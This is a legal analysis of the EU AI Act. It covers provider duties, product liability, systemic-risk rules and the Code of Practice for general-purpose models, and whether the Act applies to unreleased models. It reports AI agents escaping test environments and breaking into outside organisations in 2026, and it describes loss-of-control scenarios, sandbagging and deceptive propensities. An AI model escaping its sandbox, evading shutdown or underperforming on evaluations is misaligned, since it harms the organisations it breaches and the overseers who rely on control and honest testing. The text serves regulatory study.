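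Nannini and colleagues explain that most AI agents have much the same architecture, but the legal duties that apply depend on where the agents work, what they do and whose rights they affect. An agent that answers customers' questions about late parcels may need little more than a notice that it is an AI system. If the same model ranks job applicants, the agent's provider must meet all the high-risk requirements.

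Article 25 determines who becomes the provider when a system changes hands or purpose.

| What happens | Who has the provider's duties for the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| A software company builds a recruitment agent on a laboratory's model | The software company |
| A staffing agency sells that agent under its own brand | The agency, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| Another firm substantially modifies the agent, which remains high-risk | That firm |
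| An employer turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking applicants | The employer |
| A toy maker sells a doll with a high-risk safety component under its own name | The toy maker, even if another company made the AI |

The laboratory does not become the provider of the high-risk system in any of these cases merely because the system contains its model. This makes sense for risks that depend on how the model is used, since the laboratory may not know that its model ranks applicants in Lyon. It makes less sense for flaws that come from training, because only the laboratory can examine the training data. If the model has learned to prefer certain surnames, the software company can test for the problem and filter some of the results. Under the Act's rules on documentation and written agreements, the software company receives information from the laboratory but remains responsible for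 the outcome.

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can also take on duties for the model itself. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Most companies that adapt a model for their own customers use far less computing power than that.

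Compensation law can reach further up the supply chain. Under the Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer and from the manufacturer of the defective component that caused the defect. Each is liable for the full amount, but the claimant receives it only once. If a flaw in a general-purpose model made the talking doll harmful, the family could sue the laboratory as well as the toy maker. The laboratory would have a defence if the real cause was the doll's design or the toy maker's instructions to the laboratory.

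*Garcia* raised a similar issue. Google argued that it was not liable because it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* says one of the main questions is whether a developer like Google can be liable as a component manufacturer when its language model is built into a larger system. The court let the product claims against Google continue. It also accepted that Google might have knowingly helped Character Technologies, since Google had allegedly known of dangers in its own earlier model and supplied specialised computing services that the app needed.

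Under the AI Act, a laboratory's terms can forbid customers to build high-risk systems, and a customer who builds one anyway may have to meet the Act's duties without the laboratory's help. But under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The laboratory and the toy maker can agree only on which of them ultimately pays. If the toy maker had instead used a free model that volunteers published outside any commercial activity, the family could claim from the toy maker but not from the volunteers.

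## Systemic risk: the AI Act's separate rules for the largest models

Under Chapter V of the AI Act, a laboratory that trains a general-purpose model has duties for the model itself, and these are much more demanding if the model is among the most advanced. The laboratory usually has no duties like a manufacturer's for the dolls, robots or hiring tools that other companies build on the model.

### Why a product law needed a chapter on models

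ChatGPT exposed a gap in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which sorted AI systems largely by their intended purpose. The model behind ChatGPT could write poems, mark essays and screen job applicants, but OpenAI had not designed it specifically for any of them.

A separate chapter for general-purpose models allowed lawmakers to regulate the laboratory without guessing what its customers would do. Neither of the two options in ordinary product law worked well. If lawmakers had treated every general-purpose model as high-risk, its provider would have had to assess every listed use. Leaving all the duties to the companies that build products on the model would have made them responsible for flaws that only the laboratory could fully correct.

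Chapter V's basic duties, such as documentation, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission, these additional duties concern only a small number of providers.

### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide it into three essential characteristics:

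- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The impact can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model to the systems built on it and the people who use them.

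High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever a laboratory releases a better model. A model from 2024 that can help write malicious software will be just as able to do so in 2027, but it will no longer match the best models. Under product law, by contrast, a chainsaw is not considered safer because a more powerful one goes on sale.

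The AI Act's wording frames even a harm like an engineered pandemic as an impact on the market because the Act's legal basis is a treaty article that allows the EU to harmonise national rules for its internal market.

The definition also uses the words "reasonably foreseeable", but applies them to the harm, whereas product law applies them to how people are likely to use a product. The definition does not mention an intended purpose, so a provider cannot exclude a foreseeable attack by pointing out that it never meant its model for attackers.

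### The compute threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51*, a web page with the text as amended in July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to fall under the stricter rules. Either the model has high-impact capabilities, measured by suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria for its decision, which include a model's reach and the types of input and output it handles.

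In practice, a presumption does most of the work. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. One such operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Engineers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply.

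This measure is useful because a laboratory can calculate it before training begins. Capabilities are harder to establish, and *Recital 111* of the AI Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Under product law, a manufacturer should know its product's hazards before then.

The disadvantage is that compute measures how much computation was used to train a model, rather than what the model can do. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that the threshold can miss smaller AI systems that are deeply integrated into critical infrastructure, and catch large models that hardly anyone relies on. Improved training methods make the problem worse, because a laboratory can now train a more capable model with the same compute.

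The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published on *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web page run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, adding criteria based on capabilities, and giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

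The Act already lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. A European Commission web page described the threshold as under review in 2026, but the figure was still 10²⁵ in the text of 27 July.

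### The duties in Article 55

Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
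- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks.

The duty to protect the model from theft has little equivalent in the law on lifts or toys. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards and use it for anything, whereas the theft of a lift endangers few people. Under the Code, security measures must at least take account of attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A provider is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

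The Code also sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident. A provider has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

Article 55 does not specify how far a provider must reduce the risks it finds, whereas Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk from high-risk systems to be acceptable. The Code, a voluntary document, commits its signatories to keep systemic risks "acceptable", and so brings a central concept of product safety into these rules.

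### What following the Code gives a provider

Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Only following a harmonised standard does, and none yet covers Article 55. In the recitals to the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council described the legal effect of such codes as "limited". According to the Code itself, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

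A provider that signs a code of practice can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must design its own methods and show the Commission that they are adequate.

Following the Code would protect a laboratory less in a dispute than following a harmonised standard. Suppose the Commission suspects that a laboratory tested its model's hacking abilities too briefly. If the laboratory had followed a harmonised standard that specified the length of the tests, the law would presume compliance and the Commission would have to rebut that presumption. If it had followed the Code instead, it could point out that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations under the Code. The Commission would probably take this seriously, but it could still conclude that the tests fell short of Article 55.

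### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Code names four "specified" systemic risks, and signatories must assess all of them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive | A model guides an extremist through work that used to require a trained specialist |
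| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down |
| Cyber offence | Enabling sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | A gang uses a model to find unknown flaws in the software of many power stations |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers | A campaign uses a model to hold millions of personal conversations before an election |

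Three of these risks mainly involve people who use a model to do harm. The other, loss of control, can arise even if every user behaves well. Signatories have to plan for criminal misuse even if the assistants built on their models are not high-risk and so fall outside Article 9.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They compile a list based on the five kinds of harm in the legal definition, examine the nature and sources of each risk, and keep those that qualify as systemic. A risk is more likely to qualify if it can develop quickly, is irreversible, or allows a few people to cause disproportionate damage.

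Some sources of systemic risk are capabilities, such as planning over long periods, and others are circumstances, such as the tools a model can use and how many users it has. The Code also lists "propensities", which are behavioural tendencies such as deceiving people or colluding with other models. Traditional product law has no close equivalent, since a product like drain cleaner can burn skin but cannot deceive the people testing it.

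### Tiers, the safety margin and the decision to proceed

Each signatory writes a framework that explains in advance how it will judge risks. For each specified risk, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when the company's models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

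The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) explains that tiers specify when stronger precautions begin. Deciding which level of risk is unacceptable also forces people to be clear about how much risk they will take. A company can postpone that decision indefinitely if it writes "we will act if the model becomes dangerous", but outsiders can check whether it acted if it writes "we will act if the model passes 60% of these tests".

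The signatory then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because users connect it to new tools. The tests may have missed some of its abilities, and the safeguards may fail when people try to get around them.

If the risks are acceptable, the company may proceed. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must take measures such as restricting, delaying or withdrawing the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This commitment covers further development as well as release.

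### One risk from identification to acceptance

Suppose a laboratory wants to release a model that is good at writing and testing software. All the figures in this example are invented.

Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the laboratory has to assess it. The laboratory writes a scenario in which moderately skilled criminals use the model to break into a water company's network and cut off the water supply to 100,000 people for several days. It then collects information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with security staff at water companies.

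Next, the laboratory tests the model on 40 simulated company networks. The tests must show what a determined attacker could do with the model, so the testers use a version with as few safeguards as possible and give it hacking tools. They also have to reduce the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it can because it is being evaluated. The model breaks into 16 of the 40 networks (40%).

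Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than another model that the laboratory may treat as a safe reference, or the laboratory searched early and still found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, the laboratory must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The laboratory's framework has three tiers for hacking ability: below 20%, from 20% to 60%, and above 60%. The model is in the middle tier, so the laboratory must monitor how people use it and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Under the framework's risk limit, the laboratory will release the model only if it expects fewer than one additional successful attack of this kind every ten years.

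| | Best estimate | With safety margin | With safety margin, after new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try each year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Increase in a group's chance of success from using the model without safeguards | 5 percentage points | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Share of groups that get past the safeguards | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| Additional successful attacks per year | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

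The best estimate is 20 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05 attacks per year, which is within the limit. For the safety margin, the laboratory assumes that its tests revealed only half of the model's effect and that four times as many groups get past the safeguards. These assumptions raise the estimate to 0.4, so the laboratory cannot release the model yet.

The laboratory therefore restricts the model's most useful hacking functions to security companies it has vetted, and asks testers to try to defeat the restrictions. Based on the results, it cautiously assumes that 3% of groups would still get past them. The estimate falls to 0.06, and the laboratory accepts this risk. It still has to assess the other risks and the overall risk before release.

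The laboratory explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. The report must include the conditions under which the laboratory's reasoning would no longer hold, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, but the laboratory does not need its approval.

The calculation resembles the one for the robot vacuum cleaner, but its inputs are much weaker. Nobody knows how many criminal groups will try. If there were 40 instead of 20, the final estimate would be 0.12 and the model would fail. The Code doesn't require this much arithmetic. A signatory may express a risk as "moderate" or "critical", which avoids false precision but makes it harder for outsiders to find the weak assumption.

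### How the two regimes compare

| | Product safety law, including the high-risk rules | Rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessment starts from | The product's intended purpose and foreseeable use | The model's capabilities, which the Act presumes from its training compute |
| Harm | Mainly injury to individuals; for high-risk AI, also violations of fundamental rights | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
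| Who sets the acceptable level | The manufacturer or provider, guided by harmonised standards where they exist | The provider, in its own framework |
| Outside checks before release | A notified body for some products; none for most listed AI uses | Under the Code, independent evaluators in most cases, but they issue no certificate |
| Legal effect of following the detailed rules | Presumption of conformity, if the Official Journal cites the standard | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption |
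| Sign of compliance | Usually a declaration of conformity and CE marking | None; under the Code, a published summary if needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Main enforcer | National market surveillance authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |

The regimes differ less than the table might suggest on who sets the acceptable level. The Code leaves each laboratory to choose its own limits, and the maker of a hiring tool currently has no standard for accuracy either, though standards committees are working on one.

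### Large-scale harm from less advanced models

Hacker and colleagues object to the Act linking systemic risk to the most advanced models. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk usually means that a failure spreads from one institution to others until the whole system is in danger. A small bank with many connections can be the cause. By the same definition, systemic risk in AI would include cases that don't require a frontier model, such as many companies using models with the same flaw, or one biased model affecting hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

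They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. That law applies its systemic risk duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however simple their technology is. It also lists the risks these platforms must assess, including harm to fundamental rights.

The European Commission partly answers this objection by describing systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". The Commission could therefore designate a less capable model that is widely used. Keeping the category narrow also has a practical benefit, since the Code's testing requirements would be a heavy burden for hundreds of smaller providers.

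The reply does not fully solve the problem. Even if the Commission designates a model because of its reach, Article 3(65) still limits the risks its provider must assess to those specific to high-impact capabilities, which on a strict reading could leave very little to assess. Designation also helps little when several models fail together, because no single provider can see or correct such a failure. Risks of this kind probably need a regulator that looks at the whole market, as central banks do in finance.

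### Rights and discrimination

The legal definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights, but none of the four specified risks is mainly about them. Discrimination has no separate entry, and the entry on manipulation mentions rights only as something manipulation could undermine. During drafting, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested that the Code would make assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary.

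The final Code partly addresses this criticism. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when listing possible systemic risks, and the examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. But they may drop a risk if they conclude it is not systemic. For example, a provider could argue that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities because it occurs with small, old models too.

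This argument would also exclude cyber offence, which the Code treats as systemic even though less advanced models can help with cyberattacks. "Specific to" therefore cannot mean that only the most advanced models pose the risk. A better reading is that the risk must grow with a model's capabilities. Discrimination might qualify if more capable models are used for more decisions about people, but this is less obvious than it is for cyber offence.

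Defenders of the Code can also reply that other laws deal with discrimination. Employers are already liable for it, and the high-risk rules will cover bias in hiring tools from December 2027. But the company that builds such a tool has limited means to correct a bias the underlying model learned in training. The Code could reasonably have included large-scale discrimination in its list of specified risks, at least for models that many companies use to make decisions about people.

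### The protein model ESM3

A specialised model may fall outside the rules however dangerous it is, because only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap using ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This can help researchers develop vaccines and medicines. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the developer offers the larger ones through an online service with safety filters.

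Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intent to releasing a pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They describe these judgements as subjective. Other researchers think that current biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk. The legal question remains even if those researchers are right about ESM3, because a later model could be more dangerous.

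To count as general-purpose, a model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks. ESM3 performs several tasks, but all of them concern proteins. Recital 98 supports counting ESM3 as general-purpose, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. However, the examples of model output in Recital 99 are text, audio, images and video.

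The Commission's guidelines make ESM3 less likely to count as a general-purpose model. Their main indicator is training compute above 10²³ operations together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Training ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations, which is above the threshold, but the model generates proteins. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the category.

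If ESM3 did count as a general-purpose model, the Commission could designate it as having systemic risk even though its compute is only about a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. This is plausible, but the entry would also make sense if legislators were thinking only of language models that can also handle biological data.

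Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The Commission's best reply is that its guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so it could still treat a dangerous protein model as general-purpose. But it would have to depart from its own indicator, and the provider would challenge the decision in court. The high-risk rules are unlikely to cover such models either, because designing proteins is not a listed use. It would be clearer to regulate dangerous biological models directly, whether or not they are general-purpose.

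### Providers that set their own thresholds

In the cyber example, the laboratory chose the limit of 0.1 attacks per year. A competitor could choose a limit of one attack per year and release a model ten times as risky. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the Act relies on industry self-regulation and gives providers extensive discretion, which could weaken the limits on AI agents. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework based on the Code, with example wording and placeholder sections, but two companies could fill it in and accept very different risks.

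The Code's defenders can point out that a company has to write down and justify its limits before it knows whether its next model will exceed them. This makes it harder for the company to decide, shortly before a profitable release, that a little more risk is acceptable. Signatories may still update their frameworks, but they must record how and why they did so and give the AI Office the new version within five working days.

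The Code also says that the executive who supports and monitors a company's risk management must not be in charge of research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for these roles. Separating the roles helps when managers disagree about the evidence, but they all still work for a company that wants to sell the model.

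Product law also lets manufacturers make the first judgement about acceptable risk. This is reasonable because decades of accident records from thousands of similar products show which judgements were wrong, and standards committees use this experience. For the risks in the Code, a catastrophe could be the first clear proof that a limit was too generous. Providers therefore have a weaker claim than a toaster manufacturer to set these limits alone.

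The Commission could address this by proposing common minimum tiers for the four specified risks, while leaving companies free to set stricter ones. It receives the signatories' frameworks and model reports, so it can compare the limits companies have chosen. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. On that schedule, the first review would be in mid-2027, which would be a good opportunity to add common tiers.

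## Placing on the market, and models that cause harm before release

The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply to providers that place such models on the EU market. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers while the companies were still testing the agents. At least one of the models was not on sale anywhere, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to it.

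### Why duties begin with the first supply

Product law starts to apply when a product is first supplied because that is normally when it begins to endanger people outside the company that makes it. An unfinished lift in a workshop has no passengers, and workplace safety law already protects the engineers who work on it. The first supply is also easy to date, and the date determines which version of the rules applies. Finally, the EU passes most of its product laws to remove obstacles to trade, and a prototype that stays in the workshop isn't traded.

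Some product laws also cover products that are never placed on the market. A factory that builds a press for its own production line must meet the EU's machinery requirements, because its workers will operate it. The legal trigger is "putting into service", which under the Blue Guide happens when the end user first uses the product in the EU for its intended purpose.

Unlike a lift, which stays in the workshop without any effort by its maker, an AI agent under test can act on any computer it can reach, so it stays in the laboratory only as long as the technical barriers around it work.

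### The AI Act's definitions

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the EU market. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use in the EU. This last definition applies only to systems, so the Act doesn't cover a model until it is placed on the market.

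The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 describes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities. A model still in development may therefore fall outside the definition, even if it can already do everything the released version will do.

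The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give examples of placing a model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, these include offering the model for download, through a cloud service or a programming interface, or as part of a chatbot or mobile app. They also include using the model for certain internal processes.

According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the guidelines also count a model's life cycle from "the start of the large pre-training run". Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Any later development by the provider is part of the same life cycle and does not create a new model.

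This rule could decide some of the cases from 2026. If a laboratory trains a model it already sells further for an experiment, the experimental version is legally the same model and is already on the market. A model from a new pre-training run is legally a new model that has not reached the market, even if it has the same abilities.

According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission told Tech Policy Press that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout this life cycle. That requirement is easy to apply to a model that its provider eventually releases. If a laboratory begins pre-training in January, ignores a serious risk in July and releases the model in October, the Commission can then examine what happened in July. But if the laboratory cancels the release in August, it may never have become the provider of that model. A company could therefore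 improve its legal position by abandoning a model after an accident.

### Models that stay inside the company

A laboratory may also use a model for months without selling it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Some companies now use their best models to help develop the next ones.

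Recital 97 excludes a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and the use does not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes that a company that fails either condition is a provider even if nobody outside ever uses the model. A laboratory could therefore let an unreleased model summarise its meetings without taking on any duties, but could not let it decide which customers to ban. A model that writes training code for the next commercial model is harder to classify, because the laboratory could probably do the same work without it, but more slowly.

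Pistillo finds a second way the Act could cover internal models. A model has to be part of an AI system to do useful work. If the laboratory's staff in the EU use that system, the laboratory has arguably put it into service. Under Recital 97, a provider who builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.

The argument is plausible, but it relies on a recital rather than a binding article. It also requires use in the EU, so it would be harder to apply to a model that only staff in San Francisco can access. Pistillo considers the question open, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

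### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for cybersecurity skills had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's internal controls. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

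Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The models should have been isolated, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner left them connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and told the affected organisations four days later. Fortune (2026) reported the public announcement on 31 July. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

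To know whether the AI Act applied, the Commission has to establish which of these models, or earlier versions of them, were already on the EU market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined to say which versions are available in the EU. Public information gives only a partial answer.

| Model involved | On the EU market at the time? |
|---|---|
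| OpenAI's internal research model | Apparently not. An earlier version may have been, if OpenAI developed both from the same pre-training run |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Very probably, because Anthropic had released it to the public by June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uncertain. Anthropic launched it in June 2026, but the US government blocked it for part of that month |
| Anthropic's unreleased test model | No, unless it shares a pre-training run with a released model |

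OpenAI wrote in its report, which Andrš quotes, that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident. The wording suggests that other models took part. If one of them was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could not defend the whole incident as pre-release research.

Mythos 5 is closely related to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public. If the two come from the same pre-training run, the Commission could treat them as one model, so releasing either would count as releasing both. Companies rarely publish whether their models share a pre-training run, but the Commission can demand that information.

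### Does the Act apply to tests?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The main support for this view is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Scannell told Euronews it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent which escapes during development has been put into service.

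Zhang Ying reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63). In the Huxiu opinion piece *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), Zhang writes that OpenAI never intended to release its research model and calls the exclusion of such models a structural gap.

The Commission takes a different view. One of its officials, who spoke anonymously, said it would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. The incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

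This argument has little support in the text of the AI Act. A model provider's duties arise from supplying a model, not from harm the model causes. The definition of systemic risk mentions effects on the EU market, but it determines which risks a provider must assess, not who counts as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the duties fall on providers who place a general-purpose model on the EU market.

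The Commission might instead rely on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that enters a real company's systems is acting outside the simulation. However, an accidental break-in does not fit well with the Act's definition of real-world testing, which is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check compliance.

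OpenAI might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo compares it with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By that standard, a research model that breaks into another company is no longer under controlled conditions. But the AI Act contains no such test, and plainly scientific projects can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider is.

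Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, doesn't fully agree with either side. Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing on the market and putting into service, and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

The models differ in status, although much of this dispute treats them alike. For a model that was never on the market, the text supports Scannell's position. For Claude Opus 4.7, the exclusion in Article 2(8) seems to offer little help, because it covers only tests before a model's release. If the test took place after release, Anthropic already had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, including those that arise in its own tests. The Commission may therefore have a stronger legal case over Opus 4.7 than over OpenAI's research model, even though the OpenAI incident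 was larger.

Compensation law leaves a similar gap. Gori notes that a manufacturer can defend itself under the Product Liability Directive by arguing that a product left its control against its will. *Veedfald* (2001) concerned a fluid that Danish public hospitals made and used in a kidney transplant. The EU's Court of Justice read the corresponding defence in the 1985 directive strictly, but it also indicated that the directive does not cover use against the producer's intention before manufacture is complete. An escaped prototype comes close to fitting that description. Gori asks whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be a sufficient defence for AI, or whether the provider should have to show what it did to prevent the escape.

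Other laws can apply whether or not a product has reached the market. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### The AI Office's first enforcement steps

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Act lets the Commission escalate from demanding documents and information (Article 91) to evaluating a model (Article 92) and ordering measures (Article 93). Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model can also lead to a fine.

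The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, explained them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

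It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. Zhang lists both, but Virkkunen named no companies and said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for AI providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned recall before in connection with specific incidents.

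*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. The AI Office had found that the documents both companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient, and had sent them formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the Act's panel of scientific experts on 9 October that the Commission was asking providers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

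The Commission then asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

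Two other OpenAI incidents show how broadly the Commission reads the duty to report. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. In May, its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI filed no report about that incident, and the Commission has acknowledged that one was missing. If the Act did not apply to testing at all, OpenAI would have had nothing to report in May. OpenAI may have filed the Graz report only as a precaution, so the filing does not prove that it accepts the Commission's view.

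OpenAI could also argue that it cannot be fined for the Hugging Face break-in itself, because EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist when the conduct took place. The break-in came to light in July, and the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything that continued after that date, such as a late report or a risk assessment that the company never corrected.

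### What it means to recall a model

For AI systems, the AI Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Article 93 gives the Commission the same powers over general-purpose models without redefining the terms.

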